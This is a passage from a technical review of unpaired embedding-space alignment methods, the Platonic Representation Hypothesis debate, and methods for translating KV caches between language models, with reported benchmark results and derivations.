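Schnaus and colleagues' main experiments tried to align image models with language models that had never seen an image. Unlike two text encoders, these models receive different kinds of input. The experiments used seven image models, including several versions of DINOv2, and three ways of producing text embeddings. From MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, they gave the image model half of the training photographs and the language model the captions of the other half, so none of the captions belonged to any of the photographs. They tested on 40,504 other photographs with their captions.

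The table gives the average FOSCTTM over the 21 combinations of models, and roughly how many of the 40,504 candidates were closer than the true match. It also includes CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, for comparison.

| Method | FOSCTTM | Candidates closer than the true match |
|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP | 0.154 | 6,200 |
| GeoWarP, captions from another dataset | 0.236 | 9,600 |
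| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 | 9,000 |
| CLIP | 0.0006 | 24 |

GeoWarP did better than mini-vec2vec on 17 of the 21 combinations, and vec2vec was generally close to chance. For the second row, Schnaus and colleagues fitted the map to MS COCO photographs and to captions from Stanford Paragraph Captions, a separate dataset with longer descriptions. Most combinations aligned about as well as before. The higher average came mainly from one text-embedding method, in which Qwen3-8B first writes its own description of the scene. This step helps with short captions but hurts with long ones, which already contain the details.

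These results are well above chance, but the map is not accurate enough to find the caption of a particular photograph. On average, 6,200 wrong captions rank ahead of the right one, so the map narrows the search to about the top 15% of candidates.

This kind of translation is more useful for recognizing broad categories. To classify a photograph, Schnaus and colleagues map its vector into the text space and choose the nearest class description, such as "a photo of a dog". They call this zero-shot classification because neither the models nor the map learns from labelled examples of the task. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The correct class was among the top five choices 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 26.5% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 5% for guessing on either dataset.

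The averages combine results that differ widely between models. DINOv2 with Qwen3-8B had a FOSCTTM of about 0.02 and reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10. Alignment quality depends strongly on how similar the two models' geometries are, as measured by CKA.

GeoWarP also works on some scientific data. On measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in the same blood cells, it had a FOSCTTM of 0.089, compared with 0.121 for SCOT+, a method designed for such data. On brain scans of different people looking at pictures, it scored 0.033, compared with 0.035 for a specialized method.

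### What coarse alignment means

Schnaus and colleagues describe the alignment between images and text as coarse. The map usually places a photograph of a dog among captions about animals, but not next to the caption written for it. Searches that use the map return images of the right type of scene or object, often with the wrong details.

The study measured how well the two geometries agree when the true pairs are known, to check whether the limit lies in the models or in the method. The centres of clusters agreed much better than the points within a cluster. The ten directions in which each model's vectors vary most accounted for most of the agreement, although measures based on each point's nearest neighbours needed about 100 directions. The image and text models therefore organize broad subjects in similar ways but differ in how they arrange, say, individual pictures of dogs. A better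 algorithm that relied only on shared geometry could improve the average score, but it probably couldn't recover all the exact pairs.

Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs alone, with DINOv2's vectors as input. They then mapped captions into DINOv2's space and passed the results to the generator. To score the images, a second model answered questions about what the captions described. When the captions were encoded with MPNet and mapped without image-text pairs, the second model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for an arbitrary map and 87% for real photographs. The images usually showed the right kind of scene but often lacked specific objects. MPNet's training text included MS COCO captions, which may have helped. With Contriever, a text encoder whose training text didn't include them, the score was 44%.

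Coarse alignment can also mismatch whole groups. On another single-cell dataset, GeoWarP separated four cell lines correctly but swapped two of them when matching, the same error as swapping the cat and the dog.

### Adding a few pairs

A few known pairs can resolve such ambiguities. GeoWarP uses these pairs as extra landmarks when it matches clusters and as extra points when it fits each rotation. It weights them so that together they count about as much as all the guessed pairs.

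Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven other methods on DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, including an ordinary Procrustes rotation and a method based on relative representations. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competitor. With 100 pairs it was 3.2 times lower, and with 1,000 pairs the Procrustes rotation did almost as well as GeoWarP. Most of the other methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with none.

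The advantage comes from the unpaired data. Twenty pairs can't determine a rotation in hundreds of dimensions, but they can correct one that is already roughly right. However, this combination of models was unusually easy, and the gain may be smaller where the unpaired alignment starts out worse. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes using collections of encoders, rather than more pairs, to make unpaired image-text alignment reliable.

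### Rotating one cloud onto another

The methods so far translate a network's final embeddings. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, join the inner layers of image classifiers instead, which amounts to model stitching without labels or pairs. Their method, called HGA, doesn't match points or clusters at all. It scales all vectors to length one, so that they lie on a sphere, and turns one cloud until it overlaps the other as closely as possible. The rotation R should maximize

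$$J_\sigma(R) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the rotated vector $Rx_i$ and the target vector $y_j$, and m and n are the numbers of vectors in the two clouds.

The width $\sigma$ determines which pairs of points matter. The search begins with $\sigma$ at about 4 radians, where even opposite points count almost as much as identical ones, so only the overall shape of the clouds has an effect. It then lowers $\sigma$ in stages to about 0.1, where only points within a few degrees of each other count. The early stages often lead to a rotation that fits the overall shape but is wrong in detail, and later stages can't correct it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore start from 50 random rotations and keep the one with the highest final score.

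Pairs of identical classifiers were trained and joined with the resulting rotation. The table gives the stitched models' accuracy in percent. The Procrustes rotation used 1,024 known pairs. Latent functional maps, an earlier method, compare the clouds using graphs of neighbouring points.

| Dataset | Procrustes with pairs | HGA without pairs | Latent functional maps without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
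| MNIST | 96.8 | 96.6 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 1.4 |

HGA came close to the supervised result on all three datasets. Since no labels guided the rotation, HGA could succeed only because the classes are arranged similarly in both networks. But it had an easier task than GeoWarP. Both point clouds seem to have contained the same 1,024 images in an unknown order, so every point had a true match, and the stitched model only needed the classes to line up, not the individual images.

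Small changes to the method's settings also often had large, unexplained effects. In a test on five layers of a CIFAR-10 network, the best settings gave 62% to 76% accuracy, compared with 70% to 77% for Procrustes. However, Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose those settings using the stitching accuracy, which requires labels. Finding a decent alignment takes about an hour, and the method often still needs anchors for CLIP and word vectors.

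### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods by the data and computation they used, the type of map they produce and their main weakness.

| Method | Data per model | Cost | Map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein | Up to 20,000 words | 37 minutes on a CPU | Matching, then a rotation | Dissimilar languages |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | Word vectors | A few minutes | Rotation | Needs a good start |
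| vec2vec | Up to 1 million texts | 1 to 7 GPU days | Nonlinear | Most runs fail across backbones |
| mini-vec2vec | 26,000 texts | Under 10 minutes on a CPU | Linear, nearly a rotation | Occasional poor runs |
| GeoWarP | 250,000 texts, or 41,000 images or captions | Seconds per cluster matching | Rotation | Coarse between images and text |
| HGA | 1,024 images | About an hour | Rotation | Sensitive to settings |

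For translating between text encoders, mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP are clearly the best choices, and GeoWarP is more consistent.

Geometric methods also make it easier to recognize a good run without true pairs. Each method maximizes or minimizes a definite quantity, so users can run it several times and keep the run with the best value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that their objective closely tracked translation accuracy as it improved. In the stitching experiments, the rotations with the highest HGA scores at a width of about 0.2 also had high accuracy. At larger widths, some rotations had high scores but poor accuracy, because two clouds can have well-matched outlines even when the points inside them don't correspond.

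## When unpaired translation is possible and what it shows

Unpaired methods translate between text encoders almost perfectly, match photographs with captions only roughly, and fail completely on some other pairs of models. These methods use only the shapes of the two clouds of embeddings, so they can find the correct map only if those shapes determine it.

### Symmetric clouds

Let W be the correct orthogonal map from the source space to the target space. Suppose there is a rotation or reflection R such that xR has the same distribution as x for a random source vector x. Then xRW also has the same distribution as xW, so any score that compares the translated cloud with the target cloud is equal for W and RW. The additional losses in vec2vec can't separate the two maps either. More data improves the estimate of the source distribution but doesn't help identify the correct map.

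If four inputs lie at the corners of a square, four rotations (counting no rotation) and four reflections map the square onto itself. All eight maps fit perfectly, but only one is right. One known pair rules out six of the seven wrong maps. The remaining wrong map is the reflection across the diagonal through the known corner, and a second pair at a neighbouring corner rules it out.

An irregular quadrilateral doesn't have this problem. If its corners are (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 3) and (1, 2), the squared distances between them are 5, 10, 13, 16, 17 and 34. No two are equal, so only one matching of the corners preserves them all. But the correct map may fit only slightly better than the others. If we move one corner of a square along a side by 1% of its length, only one map is exact, and the other seven are off by only about 1%. Any larger disagreement between the two models can prevent us from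 identifying the correct map.

The worst case for unpaired translation is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Its density depends only on a vector's length, so every rotation and reflection leaves it unchanged, and even infinitely many unpaired vectors would give no information about the map.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a related limit for whitened vectors, which have equal variance in every direction. The means and covariances of two sets of whitened vectors contain no information about the rotation between them. Without pairs, that information has to come from other statistics, such as skewness. For example, the values −1, −1 and 2 have the same mean and variance as their mirror image, 1, 1 and −2, but are skewed in the opposite direction.

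### Two noisy copies of the same points

Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, worked out when recovery is possible in a simple model of the Wasserstein Procrustes problem. They draw n points $x_i$ from an isotropic Gaussian in d dimensions and create a second cloud by shuffling, rotating and adding noise:

$$y_i = Qx_{\pi(i)} + \sigma z_i.$$

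Here the vectors are columns, Q is the unknown rotation or reflection, $\pi$ the unknown shuffle, $z_i$ Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ the noise level.

Recovery is possible here despite the symmetry of the Gaussian, because both clouds contain the same points. A finite sample is irregular, like the quadrilateral, and the distances between its points reappear in the second cloud. If $d$ is at least $2 \log n$, the share of points that the best-fitting solution mismatches is very unlikely to exceed the largest of $60\sigma^2$, a constant times $d/n$, and a constant times $\log n/(d \log d)$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the first quantity is 0.15, so if the other two are smaller, at least 85% of the matches are very likely to be correct.

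In few dimensions, the points are so crowded that a little noise makes neighbours indistinguishable. Matching nearly all of them requires $\sigma$ to be far below $n^{-1/d}$, which is 0.001 for a million points in a plane. The rotation is much easier to recover, and it sends each point close to its true partner even when another point is closer. These results describe what the data determine in principle, but finding the best fit can be computationally hard. The practical algorithm from Even and colleagues is guaranteed to succeed only under stricter conditions.

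This model resembles the HGA experiments, where both clouds came from the same images, but it doesn't describe vec2vec, mini-vec2vec or GeoWarP, which learn from two sets of different texts. If text embeddings followed an isotropic Gaussian, these methods would have failed with any amount of data. Their success therefore shows that text embeddings are distributed irregularly and that different encoders share the irregularities.

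### Failures on medical scans

*What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Schnaus and colleagues' method on five datasets: two of photographs with captions, one of sounds with captions, one of chest X-rays with reports, and one of CT scans with reports. The method worked only on MS COCO, one of the photograph datasets. On CT scans, all 56 combinations of models had a FOSCTTM between 0.44 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the scans and reports clearly shared information, since the best-matched pair of directions had a correlation of 0.87.

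The trouble was that the shared directions accounted for only 0.5% to 10.5% of the variance in the CT vectors, compared with 19% to 45% on COCO. The expected squared distance between two vectors is twice their total variance, so if the shared directions hold 5% of the variance, 95% of the expected squared distance comes from features that the reports don't share.

To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues used paired data to find the shared directions, then stretched them eightfold. This left the correlations nearly unchanged, but on three CT combinations it improved the FOSCTTM from 0.50 to 0.32 after a correction for mirror images. On COCO, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter of their original scale worsened the FOSCTTM from 0.29 to 0.49, while shrinking random directions with the same variance worsened it only to 0.40.

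The correction was necessary because four of nine CT runs found the right directions but reversed some of them. In some runs, the translated scans correlated at about −0.7 with the reports along the main shared direction, instead of +0.7. Sun and colleagues tried all 1,024 ways of reflecting the ten main directions, matched the two clouds each time, and kept the version whose internal distances agreed best. This corrected all four runs without using scan-report pairs.

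The correction depended on skewness. When Sun and colleagues removed it by reversing both vectors for a random half of the scan-report pairs, the procedure corrected only one of three mirrored runs. It corrected only one of twelve mirrored runs on the sounds, so real data aren't always irregular enough for the procedure to rule out mirror images.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect different models to share irregularities. It argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene. The hypothesis predicts that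 models will agree more as they grow more capable, not that today's models already agree.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted the pairs that appeared on both lists. This score, called mutual nearest neighbours, was higher for better language models.

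Jha and colleagues propose the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They conjecture that networks with the same objective and the same kind of input, but different data and architectures, converge to a universal latent space, and that a translator between them can be learned without any known pairs. This claim covers fewer models than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it is stronger for those models, because similar neighbours alone would not guarantee a working translator.

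The near-perfect results of mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP on five text encoders support the strong version of the hypothesis better than vec2vec does, because vec2vec's training is unreliable. The weak results with CLIP don't count against the strong version, since CLIP has a different objective. For images and text, the evidence supports only coarse agreement, though Schnaus and colleagues interpret their alignment of the two as support for a strong hypothesis across kinds of input as well.

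### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training leaves less room for models to differ. They also analyse an idealized model that learns which events tend to occur together. The similarity it assigns to events a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information,

$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

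up to a constant. If each event has probability 0.1 and they occur together with probability 0.05, this is log 5, or about 1.6. The value depends on the events and not on whether a camera or a writer recorded them. Two models would therefore learn the same similarities if images and texts were both one-to-one records of the same events. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows.

Another explanation applies to models that already agree in their outputs. A language model or classifier typically computes a vector f(x) for its input and compares it with a vector g(y) for each possible output:

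$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their vectors f(x). The proof compares two outputs, a and b. The denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so taking logarithms gives

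$$(g_1(a) - g_1(b)) \cdot f_1(x) = (g_2(a) - g_2(b)) \cdot f_2(x),$$

where the subscripts denote the two models. If the vectors have M dimensions, M such equations combine into $L_1^\top f_1(x) = L_2^\top f_2(x)$, where the columns of $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the differences between output vectors. If both matrices are invertible, $f_1(x) = (L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top f_2(x)$, with the same matrix for every input.

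The proof requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of one or two thousand numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't, because it has only ten classes and its final features have 512 numbers. The theorem also covers only the last vector before the output. It allows the linear map to stretch the space, so it doesn't guarantee that a rotation will fit.

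The result also does not extend to models whose outputs are only close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. They constructed two classifiers that both place each class in its own cluster but arrange the clusters in different orders. As they lengthened the output vectors, making both models more confident, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the two representations after the best linear alignment never exceeded 0.001.

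This can happen because the theorem depends on the tiny probabilities that a confident model assigns to unlikely outputs, but KL divergence gives them almost no weight. Those probabilities reveal the model's geometry: if it gives "cat" 99.99%, the way it divides the remaining 0.01% indicates whether its representation of cats is closer to that of dogs or trucks.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equal performance doesn't ensure similar representations, though it doesn't demonstrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is large. In simpler tests, wider networks had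 more similar representations, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

The choice of training examples may matter as much as scale. Balestriero and LeCun study joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to give related inputs similar vectors without giving all inputs the same vector. They prove that separately trained JEPAs for images and text learn the same embedding up to a rotation if the related inputs are two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. The proof assumes that training is perfect and that each observation fully determines its scene. Next-token prediction instead relates the beginning of a document to its continuation, and these share incidental features, such as writing style, that photographs don't contain.

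Their experiments are consistent with this account. A text JEPA trained on 21.6 million samples matched DINOv2's neighbours about as well as a next-token model trained on 900 million samples from the same collection. A larger text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' test, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. Even the higher score means that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched.

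### How much do models converge?

Two studies from 2026 question the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For n inputs and two unrelated sets of vectors, with each vector made of d independent Gaussian numbers, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), or about 0.5 with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions. Reporting the best score over all pairs of layers further favors deeper models, because they have more chances of a high score by luck. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that reporting only the maximum also hides the layers at which similarity arises.

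Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption goes with which image and recomputing the score. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a raw score s becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with $\tau = 0.5$ becomes 0.2. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum over layers for each shuffle.

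They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 image-caption pairs from the same Wikipedia-based dataset. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of a score based on Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They consider it a refinement of the Platonic one, since identical geometry would imply identical neighbours but not the reverse.

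Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute that these neighbourhoods are local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and in such a small collection an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When they searched for the same queries' neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model. The overlap stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, to 150,000 items.

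Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Newer models partly continued the trend when capability was measured by text prediction or common-sense language understanding, but the trend levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

One experiment measured what image and text models share, using ImageNet photographs with long generated captions and taking the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Image and text models reached 83% to 92% of this ceiling in CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions with the most variation, but only 51% to 58% in a score that compares the full ranking of distances. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

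Gröger and colleagues conclude that local agreement survives closer examination and global convergence mostly doesn't, but Koepke and colleagues think that both scores measure the same coarse overlap. The larger collections used by Koepke and colleagues are the better evidence on this point, because Gröger and colleagues tested image-caption neighbours at only one collection size. The results on CKA conflict less than they seem to, because Gröger and colleagues ask whether CKA rises with capability, while Koepke and colleagues ask how high it is. CKA could be fairly high without rising much. The text JEPA's higher score also comes from the small Wikipedia test, so it may reflect better coarse agreement.

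*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such disputes by placing the criteria for agreement in a lattice, a partial order from weaker to stronger. The Platonic claim requires the strongest kind of agreement, but the neighbour overlap that supports it is one of the weakest.

### Predicting success

Schnaus and colleagues tested whether similar geometry predicts successful unpaired translation. They collected pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, and compared each pair's CKA with GeoWarP's FOSCTTM. CKA explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM, with a rank correlation of −0.82, so more similar pairs were easier to align. This strong relation is unsurprising because GeoWarP matches clusters by maximizing their CKA. The remaining 31% shows that other properties matter too.

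However, calculating CKA requires both models' vectors for the same inputs, and those pairs are missing. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet tell reliably from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. The scores that help users choose the best of several runs don't solve this, because even the best run may be wrong, as on the square, where seven wrong maps have a perfect score.

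A modest number of pairs can provide a test. Sun and colleagues use a result from random-matrix theory to estimate how many they need to distinguish a shared direction from noise:

$$n^* = d\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where d is the number of dimensions kept in each space and r is the squared correlation along that direction. In 64 dimensions, a correlation of 0.87 requires about 149 pairs and a correlation of 0.25 requires 1,088. They found that the theory described real embeddings well.

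The same pairs can also make unpaired translation unnecessary. Sun and colleagues used 200 pairs to fit a regression from CT vectors to report vectors, then applied classifiers trained on reports to the translated vectors. Averaged over 18 medical findings, the classifiers ranked a scan with the finding above one without it 75% of the time. With an unpaired map, the figure was 48%, no better than chance.

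### What a successful translation shows

Successful unpaired translation is strong evidence that two models arrange inputs in similar ways, since neither labels nor pairs could have created the correspondence. It is much weaker evidence that the models perform the same computations, because the translator uses only their output vectors. Translation from GTR into GTE's space would work exactly as well if a table listing GTR's vector for every passage replaced the GTR encoder, even though a lookup table shares no layers or computations with GTE.

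Finding that two models share an arrangement also doesn't show why they share it. Koepke and colleagues attribute the agreement on broad categories to overlapping internet data, which could produce it whether or not models are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, measured alignment may be a spurious correlation instead of a shared representation of the world.

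Even perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee that a translated vector keeps the information a task needs. Picking the right passage out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, and the task may depend on other information. Suppose the target model represents "patient 1 has pneumonia" as (3, 0.1) and "patient 2 has no pneumonia" as (5, −0.1). A translator that sets the second coordinate to zero produces (3, 0) and (5, 0). Each is still closest to the correct vector, so retrieval is perfect, but a classifier that reads the second coordinate can no longer detect pneumonia. Adding "patient 1 has no pneumonia" at (3, −0.1) to the candidates would reveal the loss, because (3, 0) is equally close to both statements about patient 1.

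An orthogonal map between spaces of equal dimension can't erase information in this way, because it is invertible. But it can still map the information to directions that the target's classifiers and decoders don't read it from. A map that is accurate only along the highest-variance directions may retrieve most items correctly but fail at a task that depends on the other directions.

Such directions can be important. In the CT data, the directions that scans and reports share accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance in the scan vectors. Yet when Sun and colleagues used 1,600 pairs to identify them, these directions predicted the medical findings better than the same number of highest-variance directions.

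## Passing internal state between language models

Translators for text encoders convert one vector per passage. A language model stores far more detail about its input in its KV cache, which holds a key and a value for every token at every attention layer. If a translator could convert one model's cache into a form another model can use, the first model could pass on this information without generating text.

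### What the cache holds

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. For a new token with query q, the layer compares q with the keys $k_1, \ldots, k_t$ of all tokens so far and outputs a weighted average of their values,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s v_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} \exp(q \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where d is the length of a key. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a text's keys and values stay the same however the text continues. The model can store them instead of computing them again for each new token. They are also the only way for later tokens to get information about the text. A target model that receives a converted copy of the source's keys and values can attend to them as if it had read the text itself.

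The main attraction of passing internal state is speed, because a model can read a whole text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tested two small models and found that the source took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while converting its cache and merging it with the target's took 0.09 seconds. A message may also leave out details that the cache holds.

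### What a translator has to reconcile

Two models' caches can differ in tokenization, number of layers and heads, vector length and position encoding. Their coordinate systems differ too, so matching the shapes isn't enough to let one model use the other's cache.

Suppose one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, match tokens that end at the same character, since both models have read the same text by that point. "Believ" in the first model therefore corresponds to "unbeliev" in the second. Fu and colleagues instead turn each of the target's tokens back into text, re-encode it with the source's tokenizer, and keep the longest token if there are several.

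Fu and colleagues pair layers starting from the top, matching the last layer with the last, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on. Chen and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of a 28-layer target is paired with layer 18 of a 36-layer source. Each layer has several key-value heads, which store separate keys and values. Chen and colleagues assign one source head to each target head and train a small network to convert the source head's vectors to the right length.

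Many models mark position by rotating each key through an angle that grows with the token's place in the text. A translator that ignored this would mix up content and position. Chen and colleagues therefore undo the source's rotation, translate the key, and apply the target's rotation:

$$\tilde{k} = R^{\text{target}}_{p'}\; T\!\left((R^{\text{source}}_{p})^{-1} k\right),$$

where p is the token's position in the source and p′ its position in the target. Values carry no such rotation, so the method translates them directly.

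### One shared space for all models

Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, connect a group of models through one shared space. Each model gets two adapters, small transformers that convert its cache into the shared space and back out of it. The models themselves stay frozen. Passing a text from model A to model B takes four steps:

1. A reads the beginning of the text, usually 128 tokens, and stores its cache.
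2. A's outgoing adapter combines the keys from all of A's layers into one vector per token, and does the same for the values.
3. B's incoming adapter expands these vectors into keys and values for each of B's layers.
4. B continues the text from this cache without having read the beginning.

Because the shared space has no layers of its own, nobody has to decide which layer of A corresponds to which layer of B.

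Training rewards B for predicting the rest of the text. If $\hat{C}^{A \to B}_{1:s}$ is A's cache for the first s tokens after translation, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{A,B}\,\sum_{t > s} \log p_B\!\left(x_t \mid \hat{C}^{A \to B}_{1:s},\, x_{s+1}, \ldots, x_{t-1}\right),$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of models, including each model with itself. This is task-loss matching with the next token as the label. Adding direct matching to B's own cache raised the average loss between two English models from 3.41 to 3.58.

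For these experiments, Dery and colleagues trained their own models with 100 to 400 million parameters, using the design of Google's Gemma 2 and a single tokenizer. The adapters worked between two checkpoints of one training run, between models with different random seeds, and between a 4-layer and a 16-layer model. They also worked between Russian and Spanish specialists fine-tuned from one parent, although this required 10 million pairs of machine-translated texts.

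Two 200-million-parameter models trained from different seeds had losses of 3.09 and 3.12 when they read the beginning of the text themselves. When each instead received the other's cache unconverted, the losses rose to 4.94 and 3.97. Converting the cache with a linear map brought them back to 3.09 and 3.11, and the best adapters lowered them to 3.06 and 3.08. The target model never read the beginning, so the translated cache almost certainly carried most of the useful content.

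In several experiments, a model improved even when the adapters mapped its own cache into the shared space and back, so the adapters themselves contribute some improvement. The small improvement over the target's own reading therefore doesn't show that the source contributed better information.

Dery and colleagues then added a fourth model to a group of three. They trained only the new model's two adapters, using two of the existing models as partners. Translation between the new model and the remaining one also worked, with only a mild loss of quality, even though the adapters had not been trained on that pair. This suggests that the adapters had learned a common format, not just a separate mapping for each pair.

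The same adapters can move a soft prompt, a short list of trained vectors that makes a model perform a particular task. After further training on about 5,800 tasks, the adapters could transfer new soft prompts between models with different seeds. A transferred prompt performed much better than a random one and nearly as well as one trained directly for the target model.

The study compares using translated caches with having the target model read the input itself. It doesn't compare them with written messages, so it doesn't show how much time or accuracy the caches gain over text.

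### One translator for each ordered pair

C2C, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a separate translator for each source and target. Both models first read the same question. For each target layer n, a small network $F_n$ takes the target's cache $C_n$ and the cache of the matching source layer m(n), and computes a correction:

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\!\left(C_n,\, C^{\text{source}}_{m(n)}\right).$$

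A trained gate can switch off the correction in layers where it doesn't help. The target then answers from the corrected cache.

Fu and colleagues trained each translator on about 500,000 instructions with responses, which took 45 to 54 GPU hours per pair of models. Accuracy levelled off after about a sixth of the training. The table shows results with Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, as the target. Accuracies are percentages averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks.

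| Source | Target alone | Source alone | Text message | C2C | Speed relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 3.5× |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0 | 32.4 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 37.0 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 14.4× |

Qwen3-4B Base scores low on its own because it often fails to follow instructions, which also makes its messages very long. C2C avoids both problems because the source model only processes the input and doesn't generate text.

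Most of the improvement doesn't require a second model. Fu and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-0.6B as its own source, a control much like the self-stitch. Average accuracy rose about 9.5 points to 46.4%, compared with the 11 points that C2C gained with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the source. The second model helped on all four benchmarks, but added only 1.5 points on average. When the researchers discarded the target's own cache and used only the translated one, accuracy fell to 20.7%, no better than guessing.

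A stronger source seems to contribute more. With a larger translator and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the source, the small target averaged 68.7%, compared with 44.6% for text messages. The source's knowledge probably accounts for much of this gain, but confirming that would require a self-source control with the larger translator. Qwen3-4B alone scored 76.6% in about the same time, so there was little reason to use the small model here.

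### A mixture of translators

In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) also train a translator for each ordered pair of models. Each translator contains two networks, and a router chooses between them for each token. The translators cover only about 30% of the layers, in one continuous block.

The position of this block in the target matters. As in stitching, an error that enters early can grow through the remaining layers, which favours a late block. But those layers also correct some errors, and a late block leaves few of them to do so. Lee and colleagues tried a six-layer block at different positions in the 12-layer GPT-2, translating the model's cache to itself, and the loss was lowest when the block was near the middle.

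The target fills in the other layers by processing the source's text again, with the translated keys and values inserted in the chosen block. Training pushes the resulting cache towards the one the target would compute alone. Training uses just 8,000 passages of 128 tokens each, about a million in total.

Lee and colleagues joined Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B in all six source-target pairs. Average accuracy on three sets of questions with fixed answers was 57.6%, compared with 60.8% when the target read the text normally. This is weak evidence of transfer because the target still reads the text and computes most of its layers itself, so it might recover the content without the source.

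Lee and colleagues report much lower scores for the shared-space design and C2C, but they didn't test either method at its best. They trained their own shared-space adapters on the same 8,000 passages, whereas Dery and colleagues used at least 12.8 million training sequences. For C2C, Lee and colleagues tested the version that discards the target's own cache.
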